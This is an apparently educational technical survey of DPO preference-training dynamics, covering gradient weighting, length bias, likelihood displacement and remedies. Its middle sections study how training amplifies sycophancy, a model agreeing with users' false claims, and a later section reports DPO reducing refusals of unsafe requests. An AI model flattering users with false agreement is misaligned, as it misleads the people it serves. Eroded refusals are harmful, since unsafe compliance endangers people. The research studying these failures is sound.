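Suppose an answer wins seven comparisons out of ten. At the start of training, the implied win rate is 50%, so every comparison has a σ term of 0.5. The wins contribute 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 upwards and the losses 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 downwards, so the answer rises. When the implied win rate reaches 70%, the wins contribute 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and the losses 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the two balance. If training on other pairs raises the rate to 80%, the wins contribute 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 and the losses 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. DPO then pushes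 the answer down even though judges usually prefer it.

If judges prefer an agreeable answer 60% of the time, the first gradient steps make it more probable, and the increase stops once the implicit rewards match that 60%. This stopping point exists only if the dataset includes the dissenting labels. With one label per pair, the observed win rate is 0% or 100%, and the implicit rewards never match it.

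The proof leaves out some interactions between answers. It implies, for example, that the probability of an answer absent from the data doesn't change, whereas the third answer in the free-logit example went from 0.300 to 0.322. With free logits, the rule about win rates holds exactly for the update to each logit, but each answer's probability also depends on the changes in all the other logits.

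### How far a pair moves before its weight fades

At beta = 0.1, the weight falls very slowly. For the σ term to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the margin must reach log 9, or 2.2, so the log-ratios must differ by 22. This is the 3.5-billion-fold change in the odds (9^10) from the beta table in the previous section. By then, the probability of the rejected answer in the three-answer example would have dropped from 0.5 to less than one in a billion, but the step would still be a fifth of its original length.

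At beta = 1, the σ term falls to 0.1 when training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one ninefold. If the reference model favours the rejected answer 1000 to 1, the policy then favours it 111 to 1. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.105, but the policy would still almost never give the chosen answer over the rejected one.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how low the loss on a pair must go before the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. If c is the logarithm of the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected answer, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss has fallen to −log σ(βc). The table applies this formula.

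| Reference odds favouring the rejected answer | Loss at reversal, beta = 1 | σ term at reversal, beta = 1 | Loss at reversal, beta = 0.1 | σ term at reversal, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.585 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.406 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 billion to 1 | 3 × 10^−10 | 3 × 10^−10 | 0.105 | 0.10 |

The last row is less unusual than it looks. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, an answer is more than 3 billion times as likely as one that is 22 tokens longer.

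Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the fading of the weight on misranked pairs "premature satisfaction". In their example, beta is 1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer 20 to 1. The policy still favours it 2.7 to 1, but the σ term has already fallen to 0.12. In their training runs they tried DPO with beta at 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the same pair would have a σ term of 0.45, only slightly below its starting value of 0.5.

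Reference models often misrank pairs, giving the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and even the best misranked about 45% of pairs. After DPO, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly. When Yuan and colleagues treated the reference model as neutral on the pairs it had misranked, the figure rose to 60.4%.

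Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and followed individual pairs through training. By the time its loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model misranked. The loss had fallen mostly because the margins grew on pairs that were already in the right order. A developer can therefore learn very little from a falling loss about whether the policy has reversed a strong habit of the reference model.

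These rankings aren't a clean measure of quality, because a longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability. On another dataset, four released chat models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability. When Chen and colleagues divided by length, the same models ranked 53% or 54% correctly. Chen and colleagues also don't claim that a model with better rankings writes better answers.

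Chen and colleagues point out that some pairs would stay in the wrong order even after perfect training. For example, if 90% of judges prefer the chosen answer, beta is 1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer 1000 to 1, the best policy still favours the rejected answer 111 to 1. When the labels reflect the 90–10 split, DPO and RLHF both have their optimum at 111 to 1, so the argument in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that they pursue different objectives in such cases seems too strong. At the start of training, the σ term is 0.5 for every pair, however bad the reference model's ranking. The gradient is therefore not small at that point, although the paper describes it as small whenever the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer.

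### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues tested training without the weight, using a method called unlikelihood training. It raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with no σ term. An optional coefficient can reduce how strongly it lowers the rejected answers, but that coefficient stays fixed throughout training. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model produced text such as the word "when" repeated over and over. Rafailov and colleagues left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were mostly meaningless.

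They blame the unconstrained lowering of the rejected answers' probabilities, which is plausible. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by lowering a rejected answer's log-probability long after the policy has stopped giving that answer. If each answer had its own independent logit, this would do no harm, because the policy would just settle on the chosen answer. In a network, however, the continued updates also change the parameters that produce ordinary text.

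This test supports using a weight that fades, but it doesn't show whether the fading has to depend on a reference model. Removing the weight also removes the reference model, which DPO uses nowhere else. Yuan and colleagues describe methods that keep a σ term but base it on the policy's own log-probabilities alone. The published evidence for the collapse is also weak, since it consists of two sample outputs with no count of how often the collapse happened.

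### Long answers

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its log-ratio and its gradient are sums too. Every token in a pair gets the same weight, whether or not it affected the judge's choice. If a rejected answer contains one false concession to the user and ten accurate sentences, the step lowers the log-probability of the accurate sentences as well. If both answers begin with the same words, however, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel, so only the tokens from the first difference onwards contribute to the step.

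Long answers also need less change per token to reach a given margin. At beta = 0.1, the σ term falls to 0.1 when the log-ratios differ by 22. Split evenly over two 10-token answers, that difference requires each token's probability to change by a factor of three, compared with the 5% to 6% given earlier for 200-token answers. For the same change per token, the σ term therefore falls much sooner on pairs of long answers.

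*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO overestimates the reward gap when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. Suppose training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.02 in both answers, so the policy hasn't learned which is better. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the log-ratios are 6 and 2, and the margin at beta = 0.1 is +0.4. With the lengths swapped, the margin is −0.4.

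Their account depends on the sign of the change. If training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.02 instead of raising it, a longer chosen answer has a negative margin and the bias reverses. They also say that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the updates. In the original example, a longer chosen answer adds more terms to the raising half of the direction, but its larger margin reduces the weight. The σ term is 0.40 when the chosen answer is the long one and 0.60 when it is the short one. Which effect is larger depends on the network and the data, so the formula alone doesn't prove that DPO must make answers longer.

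In practice, the answers often get longer. Lu and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' earlier finding that DPO-trained models tended to write answers almost twice as long as those in the labelled data. The labels may be part of the cause, since chosen answers are often longer than rejected ones. To isolate the effect of length, Lu and colleagues made two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They report that the implicit rewards were biased as predicted. However, pairs sorted by length may also differ in other ways, such as how detailed the chosen answer is.

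One remedy is to average the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes this approach with beta set to 5. This is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1 when both answers have 50 tokens, and 0.01 when both have 500. Averaging puts long and short answers on the same scale, but the averaged log-ratio is not the one in the DPO derivation, so the formula for the best policy no longer applies. Lu and colleagues prefer to sample the same number of tokens from each answer and sum only those tokens' log-ratios, because averaging smooths away the differences between tokens.

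Adding a length penalty to the loss doesn't fully remove the dependence on length either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews measurements by Park and colleagues, who found that DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on data like the training pairs, but substantially on answers the trained policy wrote itself. A length penalty made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty. If answers that correct a user differ in length from those that agree, this dependence could change how often a model agrees even when the judges had no preference for agreement.

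## Theory: when moving away from the reference model means more agreement

A policy can move far from its reference model without agreeing with mistaken users more often, because the effect on agreement depends on which answers gain probability. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out the conditions under which RLHF increases this agreement. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and measure sycophancy as the share of a policy's answers that endorse the false claim.

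They multiply the KL penalty by 1/beta, so their beta is the inverse of DPO's, and a larger value lets the policy move further from the reference model. A DPO beta of 0.1 corresponds to 10 in their formulas. All the formulas below use DPO's beta.

### The covariance theorem

The best RLHF policy gives each answer y its probability under the reference model, multiplied by w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) and divided by Z, the average of w over the reference model's answers.

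Let g(y) be any measurable property of an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Under the best policy, the average of g is

(average of g × w) / (average of w),

with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the reference model's own average of g gives the theorem:

change in the average of g = covariance of g and w / Z.

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when answers with the property tend to have larger multipliers. The result is exact at every beta and also applies to length, politeness or any other bounded property. RLHF therefore makes a policy more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when the agreeing answers have a larger average multiplier than the rest.

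### Two groups of answers

Suppose every answer either agrees with the false claim or corrects it. Write p for the reference model's rate of agreement, m₁ for the average multiplier among agreeing answers and m₀ for the average among correcting ones. The theorem becomes

change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In terms of odds this is simpler still: the best policy's odds of agreeing are the reference model's odds times m₁/m₀.

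The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia infer that there is effectively no amplification in a model that is confident in the correct answer. Their inference holds only while m₁/m₀ is moderate. At the values of beta that developers use for DPO, the ratio can be large enough to raise agreement substantially even when p is small.

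### Mixed pairs and the mean reward gap

The multipliers depend on rewards, and the rewards come from judges' choices. To connect the two, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia first look at weak optimisation, where beta is large compared with the differences in reward. There exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the agreement rate is approximately

p(1 − p) × mean reward gap / β.

The mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. When it is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement.

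They then define the *mixed-pair bias*, a statistic that can be computed from the judges' choices alone. It is the average log-odds that a judge prefers the agreeing answer, taken over all mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. If 60% of judges prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, the bias is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between its two rewards, so the mixed-pair bias equals the mean reward gap. The statistic uses only mixed pairs because comparing two agreeing answers can reveal which is better written, but not how judges value agreement against correction.

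Real preferences may not fit Bradley–Terry, in which case the bias and the gap can have opposite signs. In a four-answer example from the paper, the bias is +0.32 but the fitted rewards have a gap of −0.07. The paper also proves a limit on how far the gap can fall below the bias. If all the mixed-pair probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted model's average error on them is ε, the gap is at least the bias minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the gap is at most 0.22 below the bias, so a bias of 0.405 still guarantees a positive gap. With an error of five points, the gap could be up to 0.56 below the bias, so the same bias no longer guarantees a positive gap.

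The theorem does not settle whether real labels favour agreement, which is an empirical question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that labels might do so because a judge may find a supportive answer kinder or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

### A worked example in DPO's terms

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and judges prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons in every mixed pair. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all correcting answers. The reward gap is then 0.405, and the odds of agreement are multiplied by

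exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

At beta = 0.1, this factor is 1.5^10, or 57.7. The reference odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the new odds are 24.7 and the policy agrees 96% of the time. At beta = 1, the factor is 1.5 and agreement rises only from 30% to 39%.

If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the same factor raises agreement to 37% at beta = 0.1. The table shows how these results change with the judges' preferences.

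| Judges preferring agreement | From 30%, beta = 1 | From 30%, beta = 0.1 | From 1%, beta = 1 | From 1%, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 51% | 31% | 39% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% | 1.5% | 37% |

At beta = 0.1, a 51% preference for agreement raises the odds of agreement about as much as a 60% preference does at beta = 1. The same low beta also amplifies a preference for correction. If judges prefer correction 60–40, a policy that started at 30% agreement ends up agreeing less than 1% of the time.

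The reference model still matters at beta = 0.1. If it agrees with the user 1% of the time and 60% of judges prefer agreement, the best policy still corrects the user 63% of the time. The reference model can also preserve unwanted agreement. If it agrees 99% of the time and 60% of judges prefer correction, the best policy still agrees 63% of the time. Yang and colleagues give the general condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The best policy ranks a pair as the judges do only if the reward gap divided by beta exceeds the reference model's log-odds in favour of the other answer. In both examples, the reference model's odds are 99 to 1, above the limit of 57.7 to 1.

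Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule while studying why preference training makes models' answers less varied. When there are two answers, the best policy gives each a probability proportional to its reference probability times q^(1/β), where q is the share of people who prefer that answer. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises these shares to a power between 10 and 100. If people split 80–20, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the majority's answer gets a probability of 99.9999%.

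Slocum and colleagues propose a modified penalty that can make the policy match the population's split instead of exaggerating it. This would help with diversity but would not eliminate sycophancy, since a policy that reproduced a 60–40 preference for agreement would still endorse false claims in most of its answers. They also note that exaggerating the majority view can be useful when disagreement among judges is mostly noise.

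### Where the mean gap points the wrong way

The mean reward gap is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak, and DPO at beta = 0.1 usually optimises much more strongly than that. In the worked example, the weak-optimisation formula predicts a rise of 8.5 percentage points at beta = 1, close to the true 9.1. At beta = 0.1 it predicts a rise of 85 points, which is impossible from a starting rate of 30%.

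Its sign can also be wrong. In each row of the next table, the reference model agrees 30% of the time. The second and third rows are numerical versions of two counterexamples from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

| Rewards of agreeing answers | Rewards of correcting answers | Mean gap | Agreement, beta = 1 | Agreement, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.405 | all 0 | +0.41 | 39% | 96% |
| 90% at 0.405, 10% at −4.6 | all 0 | −0.09 | 37% | 96% |
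| all 1 | 90% at 0, 10% at 2 | +0.80 | 42% | 0.02% |

In the second row, judges mildly prefer most of the agreeing answers but strongly dislike a few, perhaps because those few are dangerous. They choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the strongly disliked answers make the mean gap negative. Agreement falls only if beta is above about 10.5. At ordinary settings, agreement rises almost as much as in the first row, because the best policy drops the disliked answers and keeps the other agreeing ones.

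In the third row, a few excellent corrections have the highest reward. Mild optimisation increases agreement, as the mean gap predicts. Strong optimisation concentrates probability on these corrections, so agreement almost disappears.

When beta is small, comparisons between two agreeing answers also affect how often the policy agrees, because they help determine how widely the rewards within that group are spread. Suppose half the agreeing answers have a reward of 0.5, half have −0.5, and every correction has 0. The mixed-pair bias is zero, but at beta = 0.1 the odds of agreement rise 74-fold and the policy agrees 97% of the time. An audit of a dataset for DPO should therefore look at the highest-reward answers in each group as well as the averages.

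### From the ideal optimum to a real DPO run

The covariance theorem relies only on the formula for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO has the same best policy under the assumptions set out earlier, so the 96% and 37% figures are also limits for an ideal DPO run at beta = 0.1.

A version of the theorem holds for every trained policy, however training went. The ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(implicit reward/β), so the change in agreement is always the covariance of g with that ratio. But this is only an identity, and applying it requires already knowing how training changed the answers' probabilities. Predicting those changes from the judges' choices requires the theorem's assumptions, and real runs violate several of them.

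A real network shares parameters between answers, so it could become more sycophantic even from data in which judges prefer the correction in every mixed pair. Suppose that in the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, described earlier, the best answer, with a reward of 3, is a correction, and the other two, with rewards of 2 and 1, are a well-written and a badly written agreement. Judges prefer the correction in both mixed pairs, but nearly all the data compares the two agreements. The policy has only one parameter, and changing it to favour the better agreement over the worse one also makes the correction less likely. At θ = 0.5, agreement has risen from 67% to 81%.

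Weak preferences are also slow to learn. When 60% of labels favour agreement, the opposing pushes largely cancel, so the initial push is only a fifth as strong as it would be with a unanimous preference. Learning the 60–40 split perfectly lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. At beta = 0.1, this requires the log-ratios of the two groups to differ by 4.05. If training stops when they differ by 2, a policy that started at 30% agreement agrees 76% of the time, instead of the 96% it would reach at 4.05.

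At smaller values of beta, the ideal policy is even further away, and the updates can also shrink, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out. A developer who lowers beta but keeps the same number of steps therefore can't expect the full increase in the table.

Training can also overshoot. Fisch and colleagues showed that the loss has no finite minimum when each pair has only one label, so nothing in the loss stops a network that memorises each label at a 60–40 preference. The network can end up near 60% only if it treats many different prompts as similar, so that their conflicting labels offset each other. How far real networks do this has to be measured.

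Finally, the calculation uses pairs of answers that the reference model wrote. If other models wrote the answers, the bias in the dataset may differ from the bias over answers the policy would give. Because real training can depart from the calculation's assumptions in so many ways, the 96% figure is not a forecast. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues found that preference training often changed sycophancy very little in the released open models they tested.

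### Tests with reward models

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested parts of their account on factual questions from existing benchmarks. Some prompts included a hesitant suggestion from the user, and others challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers with a system instruction to support the user and 64 correcting answers with a system instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

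The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. This is evidence that reward models often score agreement with a mistake above correction, though they scored correction higher on most prompts. The share also doesn't measure the size of the score differences, so it doesn't show on its own whether optimisation would raise the average rate of agreement.

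Some of the gaps may have other causes. The two system instructions could produce answers in different styles, and the paper does not control for length or enthusiastic tone. In one of its prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the count includes those prompts, some of the positive gaps reflect a reward for correct answers.

The next experiment used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A similar theorem describes its effect on agreement, but with a different multiplier. An answer that scores at least as well as a fraction U of the reference model's answers becomes N × U^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Because the multiplier never exceeds N, best-of-16 can't raise a 1% agreement rate above 16%, whereas DPO's ideal optimum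 has no such limit.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia split the prompts by the sign of the mean reward gap and sampled answers from a separate SFT model based on Llama 3. Larger values of N increased agreement with the user's mistake where the gap was positive and reduced it where the gap was negative. Some pattern like this was likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the experiment does show that a gap measured on answers written under instructions carries over to answers another model gives without those instructions.

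They also found that a version of the SFT model trained further by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the SFT model, but this result comes from a single checkpoint. None of these experiments involved a DPO-trained model. A direct test for DPO would compare the implicit rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, then check whether the difference predicts the change in behaviour.

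### A penalty on agreement

The theory also suggests a remedy. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the reference model does, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. They prove that there is exactly one, and that RLHF reaches it if one subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false claim. The amount is

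λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the worked example λ is 0.405, which cancels the judges' preference and returns agreement to 30%. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so the relative probabilities within each group stay as they were under ordinary RLHF.

This penalty only prevents agreement from increasing. If the reference model already agrees with false claims 30% of the time, so will the corrected policy. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the paper offers a version with one λ for all prompts. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

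The same correction can be made in DPO's loss, although DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract λ. The modified loss adds λ to the margin inside σ when the chosen answer agrees and the rejected one corrects, and subtracts λ in the opposite case. With 60–40 labels and λ = 0.405, this loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where the policy is as likely to agree as its reference model. The paper doesn't test this or any other form of its penalty in training.

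Either version requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to identify false claims. Unless the penalty applies only to false claims, it would discourage agreement with users who are right. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can endorse a claim by leaving out the evidence against it. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by replacing open agreement with hints that the detector misses.

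Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying that they liked or disliked each one, and applied best-of-N selection with N up to 32. Larger values of N made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, and less under the corrected reward.

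Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite this experiment as empirical support for a single penalty across prompts. It shows that a penalty on detected sycophancy can work under selection. But Papadatos and Freedman chose the size of their penalty by comparing the spread of the two scores rather than using the formula for λ, and they warn that probes can be brittle. Opinions about poems also contain no false claim to correct, so the experiment can't show whether such a penalty would still let a model agree with users who are right.

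## Measurements during training: when the chosen answer also becomes less likely

DPO can make the chosen answers less likely even as the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers from the start to the end of a training run that reduces the loss. Several groups had already seen such falls. Razin and colleagues investigated what causes them and which answers gain the lost probability.

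### Why the loss allows it

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so a policy can reduce it by lowering the log-probabilities of both answers, as long as the rejected answer's falls further. In the earlier pair, the reference model gives log-probabilities of −45 to the chosen answer and −48 to the rejected one. A policy that gives them −42 and −50 has a loss of 0.47 at beta = 0.1. A policy that gives them −50 and −60 has log-ratios of −5 and −12, a margin of 0.7 and a lower loss of 0.40, although it makes the chosen answer about 150 times less likely than the reference model does.

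Part of the fall occurs because any move away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own answers. Averaged over those answers, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, which is negative whenever the two differ. For example, when training moves a policy from 50–50 to 80–20 between answers A and B, the log-probability of A rises by 0.47 and that of B falls by 0.92, an average change of −0.22 under the original 50–50 split. If developers first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers, its typical answers come to resemble them, so the chosen answers are likely to become less probable too. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues predicted a fall in the chosen answers on theoretical grounds in 2024.

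### Ordinary training runs

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. Under DPO, the chosen answers first became more likely and then less likely, and they always fell more slowly than the rejected ones. Paraphrases of the chosen answers fell faster than the chosen answers themselves. The declines were steeper when DPO followed ten epochs of SFT rather than one.

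Mouiche and Bahi (2026) report in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that, for the smallest Pythia model on the Anthropic data, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 on average and that of the rejected answers by 26.35. The typical chosen answer thus became about 150,000 times less likely, while its probability relative to the rejected answer rose almost two-million-fold. In a 200-token answer, a fall of 11.9 makes each token only about 6% less likely on average.

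*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Under standard DPO, the chosen answers' implicit reward rose briefly, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. The rejected answers' reward also fell. By Razin and colleagues' definition, such a decline counts as displacement only if the chosen answers are less likely at the end of training than at the start.

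### One prompt and one token

Earlier explanations for why the chosen answer becomes less likely were limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested these in a simplified experiment. They used the Persona dataset by Perez and colleagues, in which each prompt contains a statement and the model replies with one token to show whether it agrees. They gave each prompt a chosen and a rejected token, ran one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly selected prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts.

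The table shows the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and after its largest fall during training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
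| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The falls in the chosen answer's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest, for Llama's "Yes", is one of the least worrying because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case and to versions with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes". Catastrophic displacement happened mainly when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

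They found similar falls in base models that had not been through SFT, and when they used IPO instead of DPO. An 8-billion-parameter network also has ample capacity to learn one token for one prompt. So none of the causes proposed earlier is necessary for displacement, though each could still make it worse.

### Why "No" can lose to "Yes"

With free logits, the chosen answer's probability rises at every step, but a language model's logits aren't free. The model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its unembedding vector. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

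DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This helps every token whose vector points the same way. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, one for negation and one for emphasis, and consider only the movement of the hidden embedding:

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vector | (2, 0) | (3, 2) | (−2, 0) |
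| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | −1 | −3.5 | +1 |
| Probability after | 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.46 |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−1, −2), and the table shows the result of moving half that distance. The move raises the odds of "No" against "Never" twelvefold, as DPO is meant to do. But "Never" is the stronger negation, so moving from "Never" towards "No" also means moving away from negation and towards "Yes".

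Training also changes the unembedding vectors, which raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, without changing the others. If the hidden embedding stays fixed, these are the only changes to the logits, as in the free-logit case. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can't become less likely in that case, so displacement of a single token requires the hidden embedding to change.

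### Longer answers and the CHES score

For answers of any length, a small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability by

learning rate × weight × (g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻),

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. The chosen answer falls when its gradient overlaps more with the rejected answer's gradient than with itself. Jian and colleagues tracked the bracket while training a small Qwen model. It started positive and later turned negative, which matched the rise and fall of the chosen answers.

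Computing full gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure from hidden embeddings, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is high when H⁻ overlaps strongly with H⁺. For example, if H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with H⁻ = (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3, while one with H⁻ = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. The theory predicts that the chosen answer's likelihood will fall more for the pair with the higher score. The exact expression also multiplies the dot product of each pair of embeddings by a coefficient. The CHES score sets these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets tested.

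To test the prediction, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. For all the models, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell. In the groups with low scores, the chosen answers became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted how far the likelihood fell.

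Answer length complicates this result. Hidden embeddings usually have positive inner products with each other, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues did not test length alone as a predictor here, so this result doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of length. When filtering data, they used a version of CHES that divides each sum by its number of tokens.

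### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested for harm in a realistic setting. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers per request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. After DPO on these pairs, which should have made the models refuse more often, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

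The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Such a pair is like a comparison of "No" with "Never". It trains the model on which refusal is better, and probability can shift to compliance. Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs in which both answers complied, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

This is the strongest evidence that displacement can reverse a dataset's purpose, but it comes from two fairly small models trained only on refusals. Razin and colleagues do not claim that this happens everywhere. They point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there.

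### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain the falls differently. They start with what happens when training only lowers one token's probability. The gradient lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest token gets the largest boost. Here is one step on a rejected token that was already rare:

| | Likeliest | Second | Third | Rejected |
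|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +0.80 | +0.15 | +0.04 | −0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability was already close to zero, yet the most likely token gained 0.09, mostly from two tokens that the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability, and show that the effect is strongest when the rejected token is unlikely and the distribution is already concentrated. A chosen answer can also become less likely if its tokens are not the ones the model ranks highest.

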